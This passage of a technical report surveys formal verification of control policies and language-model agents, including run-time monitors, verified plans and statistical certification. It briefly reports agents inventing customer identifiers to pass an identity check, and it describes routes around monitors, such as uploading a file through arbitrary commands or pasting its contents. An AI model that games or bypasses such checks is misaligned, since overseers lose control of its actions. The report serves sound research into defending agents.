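VESPA can represent the pieces as boxes or zonotopes. Cutting a box at a threshold gives two exact boxes, but VESPA usually has to over-approximate the plant's step. A linear plant maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, but cutting a zonotope usually leaves a shape that isn't one, so VESPA has to enclose that shape in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole, where the policy switches actions often, and zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, where the car's position and velocity are closely linked.

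#### High reward without a proof

In CartPole, a policy earns one point for every step until the pole falls too far or the cart leaves the track, so the reward fully reflects the safety requirement. König and colleagues selected six trees, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL, that averaged at least 490 points out of 500. None could be verified for 200 steps, and one could be verified for only 27.

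König and colleagues found real runs in which two of the six trees failed before step 200. One of these two failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of revealing the fault. Bastani and colleagues' CartPole proof covered ten steps of a simplified linear model, and all six trees can be verified for ten steps.

#### Results of retraining

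| | CartPole | MountainCarContinuous |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Stay safe for 200 steps | Reach the goal within 200 steps |
| Before retraining | 63.8 steps verified on average | 0 of 60 runs start with a safe policy |
| With counterexamples | At least 92.7 steps | 53 of 60 runs end with a proof |
| Same loop without counterexamples | At least 85.2 steps | 46 of 60 runs end with a proof |
| Mean reward, before and after VESPA | 496, 423 | 84, 92 |

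On CartPole, two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them. No run reached a proof for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory, so the final averages are lower bounds. On MountainCarContinuous, the proofs cover every start position that the environment allows, whereas earlier proofs covered 15% to 30% of them. Retraining, verifying and keeping the better tree produced most of the improvement there even without counterexamples.

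A "safe" verdict from VESPA is a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict can be spurious. Spurious verdicts were rare on MountainCarContinuous. König and colleagues divided the start positions into small regions, simulated runs from the regions that VESPA did not prove safe, and found a real failure in 98.6% of them.

The CartPole violations are less reliable. In 21 cases, König and colleagues split the starting region behind the first reported violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of those cases, every box was safe beyond the step of the reported violation, so the violation was spurious. They argue that spurious violations do little harm because retraining on the counterexamples still helps. But more verified steps may mean a policy has become safer, easier to analyse, or both.

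### A less successful case: the gliding drone

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) applies robust training to the controller of a small drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The controller, a network with only 11 hidden neurons, shifts the drone's centre of mass every half second to steer it along a straight, sloping path.

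They first checked the network in isolation. One property required it to pitch the drone down whenever the drone was more than a certain distance above the path. With standard training, the smallest distance for which they could prove this was 46 units. Adversarial training reduced that distance to 30, and training for specific properties reduced it to 27 at best. For the corresponding property below the path, the smallest distance was 42 with every method. The horizontal positions in the training data ranged from about 0.5 to 42. Kessler and colleagues call regions this wide useless in real applications.

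In the closed loop, the drone had to be within 2 units of the path after 20 seconds. CORA proved this for the adversarially trained network but not for the standard one. But the starting states varied in only one of the six variables, because the computed sets grew too large when more of them varied. Even after Kessler and colleagues simplified the equations of motion, some calculations took more than eight hours. They also note that the adversarially trained network may simply have been better at following the path.

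The main obstacle was the plant, whose equations have far more nonlinear terms than those in the competition benchmarks. Training can make a policy easier to analyse, but it does not change the plant's equations.

### What easier proofs cost

Policies that are easier to verify often perform somewhat worse. VESPA's mean CartPole reward fell by 73 points, though the median was still 492, so a minority of runs account for most of the loss. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because retraining stopped each run at 200 steps, while the reward counts up to 500. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree earned 96% of the network's reward.

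That tree needed 9,757 nodes, far more than the trees for the simpler tasks. Trees grow quickly when a decision depends on several variables together. Suppose a policy should brake when position plus speed exceeds 1, and both lie between 0 and 1. A network can add the two numbers directly, but a tree has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. Even with 25 equal stairs, which take 50 leaves, the tree gives the wrong action in 1% of the square. Images would be harder still, because a single pixel carries little information about which action to take. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image.

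Robust networks don't have this limitation, but the ones with closed-loop proofs are also small. No network in the 2026 competition had more than a thousand neurons. Wendl and colleagues also trained a controller for a simulated hopping robot. Training took almost eight times as long as with the standard method, and the controller did better under noise and attacks. But they know of no tool that can compute reachable sets for such a robot, so its safety remains unproved.

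## How much of this applies to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a command that sends an email or changes a booking. It is a policy in this report's sense because it maps a history of text to an action. Its plant is everything the tools can reach, including databases, websites and people, and there is no agreed mathematical rule for how all of these change from one state to the next. Many requirements also use words such as "harm" that have no formal definition.

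Language models are far larger than any network that the closed-loop tools can handle. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lumos* that verification from the weights doesn't scale to such models, gives very loose bounds, and needs weights that the developers of proprietary models don't release. They also consider some failures inevitable across so many possible prompts. If so, a proof covering every prompt is usually impossible because the claim to be proved is false.

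### Rules that stay precise

Some requirements concern only the order of tool calls, and these can be as exact as any rule for a controller. Take the rule "never send a file outside the organisation before approval". Let send(f) mean that the agent sends file f to an outside address, approve(f) that a manager approves it, and U "until". In LTL, the rule for every file f is

□¬send(f) ∨ (¬send(f) U approve(f)).

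Under this rule, the agent either never sends file f or doesn't send it until a manager has approved it. The first half is necessary because "until" requires the approval to come eventually. Without the first half, an agent that sent nothing would break the rule whenever a manager left a file unapproved. The rule is a safety property, and a log in which the agent reads a file and then sends it without approval is a complete counterexample.

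The formula covers less than the English sentence suggests. An agent could get approval for a draft, change the file and send the new version. It could also paste the contents into a message, which involves no send(f). *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second gap with conditions on where data comes from. One of its airline rules requires a refund amount to derive from a reservation the agent has looked up.

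Rules about what must happen later are harder to enforce. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) gives the example □(search ⇒ ◇cite), which requires a citation after every search. Because an agent's run ends, the rule gets a definite verdict, but by then it is too late to block anything. AgentLTL therefore checks such rules after the run and enforces the others during the run by blocking calls.

"Harm" doesn't correspond to any event in a log. A designer can replace it with a list of precise rules or a classifier, but any proof then applies to that substitute rather than to harm itself. Translating English into formulas is also unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

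### What each method guarantees

| Method | What the guarantee covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing rules on each action | Every run of the agent and monitor together | The monitor sees every action and reads it correctly |
| Proving the checking code correct | The code, for all inputs that its contract allows | The contract matches the intention, and the code receives the right inputs |
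| Model checking a model learned from logs | The probability of a violation in the learned model | The agent keeps behaving as it did in the logs |
| Statistical certification | The rate of violations over a stated distribution of prompts | Prompts in use follow that distribution, and the scoring is right |

### Enforcing rules at run time

A run-time monitor intercepts each action before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing such monitors. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, if the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient isn't a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. The rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions in tests with household agents, and they added only milliseconds of delay. But a rule catches only the cases its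 condition describes. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for household agents, they missed 29% of the risky cases.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call against the whole history. One of its rules lets a customer-service agent open an order only after identifying the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the log and uses a solver to check whether the rules still hold. If they don't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. The share of tasks without a violation rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

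A monitor that uses temporal logic can still miss violations. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract linear temporal logic rules from policy documents. Some of these rules may be wrong, so ShieldAgent gives each one a learned weight and compares how well the rules are satisfied with and without the proposed action. It detected 90.1% of the rule violations in its tests.

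A strict rule may also depend on an uncertain fact. Suppose a classifier estimates that two messages an agent wants to pass on have a 45% and a 25% chance of being confidential. A monitor that blocks single messages above 50% lets both through. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they aren't. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper limit on this risk that holds whatever the correlation. It assumes that attackers can't influence the classifier's errors, which is a strong assumption if an attacker can write the text it reads.

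#### Why this proves nothing about the model

Agent-C's guarantee for rules such as "identify the customer first" rests on a proof by induction. An empty log of calls satisfies the rules, and Agent-C lets through only calls that keep them satisfied, so the log satisfies them after any number of calls. The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it would hold even for a program that produced calls at random.

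The proof therefore applies to the model and the monitor together. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 22.6% of tasks. The proof is also simpler because it doesn't require analysing the model's weights. But the guarantee fails if the agent can bypass the monitor. For example, an agent that can run arbitrary commands might upload a file without calling the "send" tool.

#### Safe runs that finish the task

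A monitor that blocked every call would also achieve 100% compliance, so the share of tasks that an agent completes safely matters as much as compliance. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on airline and retail tasks. Enforcement intercepted up to 94% of the forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. The models often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. After a blocked action, the better model recovered 21% of the time on simpler tasks and almost never on complex retail tasks.

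Soteria, He and colleagues' system, tries to avoid dead ends by verifying a plan before the agent calls any tool. A language model writes the plan as a graph of steps and conditions, and the program verifier Dafny checks that

- every tool call meets the tool's stated requirements;
- the plan can't get stuck;
- every path through the plan obeys the policy.

In one example, the plan cancels a booking made within 24 hours but doesn't check whether the passenger has already flown. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it. Because Dafny checks whole paths, it can also enforce a rule such as "after writing a file, read it back", which a monitor can't enforce by blocking single calls.

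He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and recorded no violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria safely completed 88.0% of airline tasks, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. On a benchmark of long office and file tasks, it safely completed 18.6%. Without safeguards, the same model completed 30.2% of those tasks, but only 11.6% without a violation.

The 100% compliance comes from Soteria's run-time monitor. Without the monitor, only 80% of GPT-5.4-mini's runs on the airline tasks complied, even with verified plans, because the model can depart from its plan. The score measures compliance with the same formulas the monitor enforces, so it can't reveal a mistake in them. He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark writing and checking 24 to 41 formulas, and found some wrong or missing formulas only when they audited the results.

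### Proofs about the code that checks actions

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies formal proof to the monitor itself. A language model turns an English request into a Python function that allows or forbids an action, along with a contract the function must satisfy. The program verifier Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the contract for every input the contract allows. If the proof fails, the model revises the code.

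At run time, another language model reads the agent's text and extracts the function's inputs, and the proof doesn't cover this step. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, an email goes to two people, but the text gives one person's address and only the other's name. The expected output contains both addresses, so the model has to guess the second. A function that checks for company addresses could then correctly approve an address that the real message doesn't use.

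VeriGuard performed well in tests, but the proofs contributed little to the results. On a benchmark of attacks against agents that use Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the attackers' success rate from 51.9% to zero. The rate was already zero before Miculicich and colleagues added the formal verification step, and a simpler safeguard that asks a language model to judge each action also reduced it to zero. However, agents completed 63.3% of their tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the simpler safeguard. On a benchmark of web tasks, VeriGuard with GPT-4o still missed 1% of the forbidden actions. Miculicich and colleagues say that the guarantee also depends on a user checking that the contract expresses what the user meant.

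### Models learned from logs

A monitor can also estimate how likely a run is to stay safe. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts followed another in the logs. In the paper's example, the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 of those times, so that transition gets a probability of 16.85%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, from which a model checker can calculate the probability that the agent stays safe. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a chosen threshold.

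With household agents, prompting the model again at such moments reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but led to fewer completed tasks. In driving tests, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

Unlike a proof about enforcement, this calculation depends on how the agent behaves. The model checker's answer is exact for the chain, but the chain is estimated from the logs. More logs make the estimated probabilities more accurate, but they can't restore information that the chosen facts leave out. Suppose the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the facts don't include elapsed time, the chain is in the same state whether the agent has been away for one minute or nine. A new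 version of the language model may also behave differently from the one that produced the logs.

### Statistical certification

Statistical certification treats the model as a black box. A designer using Lumos, a language by Chaudhary and colleagues, writes a program that generates random prompts, which makes the distribution explicit. The certifier draws independent prompts, counts the responses that violate the specification and calculates a confidence interval for the violation rate, usually by the Clopper–Pearson method. The interval contains every violation rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. For 30 violations in 300 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 14%. With no violations in n prompts, the upper limit is close to the 3/n bound.

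Many published certificates show that a model fails often. With 95% confidence, Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one set of adversarial prompts. The vision model Qwen-VL gives unsafe or incorrect responses at least 90% of the time in scenarios where a car turns right in the rain.

*BEAVER* (2025) samples prompts and, for each one, computes guaranteed bounds on the model's whole distribution of responses, so only the choice of prompts is random. With 300 adversarial privacy prompts, it found that at least 42% of the distribution was risky for each of five models. It counted unsettled prompts as not risky, so the true share may be higher.

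Mistakes in scoring an agent's trials can introduce more error than sampling does. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) pools 1,000 trials to bound how often an agent picks a suitable tool, which keeps the sampling margin below three percentage points. But a language model helps score the choices, and its scores matched those of human reviewers on only 93% of 200 audited outcomes. Correcting the errors found in the audit moved some bounds by up to five percentage points.

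Long conversations weaken the guarantees further. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 95% whatever came before, the guaranteed probability that the whole conversation is safe falls to 36% after 20 turns and 8% after 50. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups similar parts of conversations and obtains a bound about twice as high, which would still be only about 16% after 50 turns.

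All these certificates apply only to the stated distribution. An attacker is free to choose a prompt that the certifier would almost never draw.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
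- a safety specification, which states the property that the system must satisfy;
- a verifier, which provides assurance that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The world model should cover all future effects that matter for the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them, but it needn't describe everything. The closed-loop proofs for controllers have the same structure, with the plant's equations as the world model. Soteria also has this structure on a small scale, with tool descriptions as the world model, policy formulas as the specification and Dafny as the verifier.

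The world model is the weakest part when an agent works in an open environment. If the world model treats an archive as internal storage, but an outside contractor can read it, a correct proof that no file leaves the organisation would be wrong about the real system. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, stresses that predictive accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety, because errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions.

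One response is to learn world models that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic abstraction alongside their predictive model, and cites earlier research in which learned models came with a measurable error. The proposal is still a research agenda. The difficulty of verifying large networks is less of an obstacle to it because its definition also accepts assurance weaker than a proof, and because a verifier can check a plan or an action instead of the network.

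Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks by language-model agents. They rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very uncertain. Soteria, which came out later, guarantees that its listed rules hold over whole runs, but only for tools with well-defined behaviour. For an agent with free access to the web, the tool descriptions would have to cover other people's websites and how those people react.

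### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case, however much computing power it has. A case is a string of bits, x, that records an input, the system's output and the policy. Its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a string of a million random bits almost certainly has complexity close to a million.

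The argument has four steps:

1. Assume that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least a fixed share 1/2^d of all strings of length m comply with their policy.
2. Fewer than 2^(m−d) programs are shorter than m − d bits, which is too few to print all these compliant strings. So there are compliant cases of arbitrarily high complexity.
3. Suppose the verifier could prove statements of the form "x complies and K(x) > n" for arbitrarily large n. A program could then go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one for such a statement and print its x.
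4. This program needs a fixed number of bits plus roughly log n bits to store n. For large n, that is less than n, which contradicts K(x) > n. So beyond some n, the verifier can't prove any such statement.

Hasan's argument doesn't establish that the verifier can't certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. Its last two steps only rule out proofs of "x complies and K(x) > n". Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the second part, K(x) > n, can't be proved when n is beyond some limit, but a verifier only needs to prove "x complies" to certify a case.

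The gap appears in a simple policy under which a case complies if its last bit is 0. Half of all strings comply, so the assumption in step 1 holds, and some of them are arbitrarily complex. Yet a verifier can certify each by checking its last bit. Similarly, under the rule about sending files, a log with a million random file names has very high complexity, but a monitor can check the approvals in one pass.

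Verification has limits when compliance is undecidable, for example when it concerns everything a system might ever do. Even then, a verifier that can't certify every compliant case can still certify many, and an invariant may give a particular system a short proof. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each case, which saves the verifier from searching for one. This doesn't enlarge the set of cases that a fixed verifier can certify, because the verifier accepts the same proofs whoever finds them.
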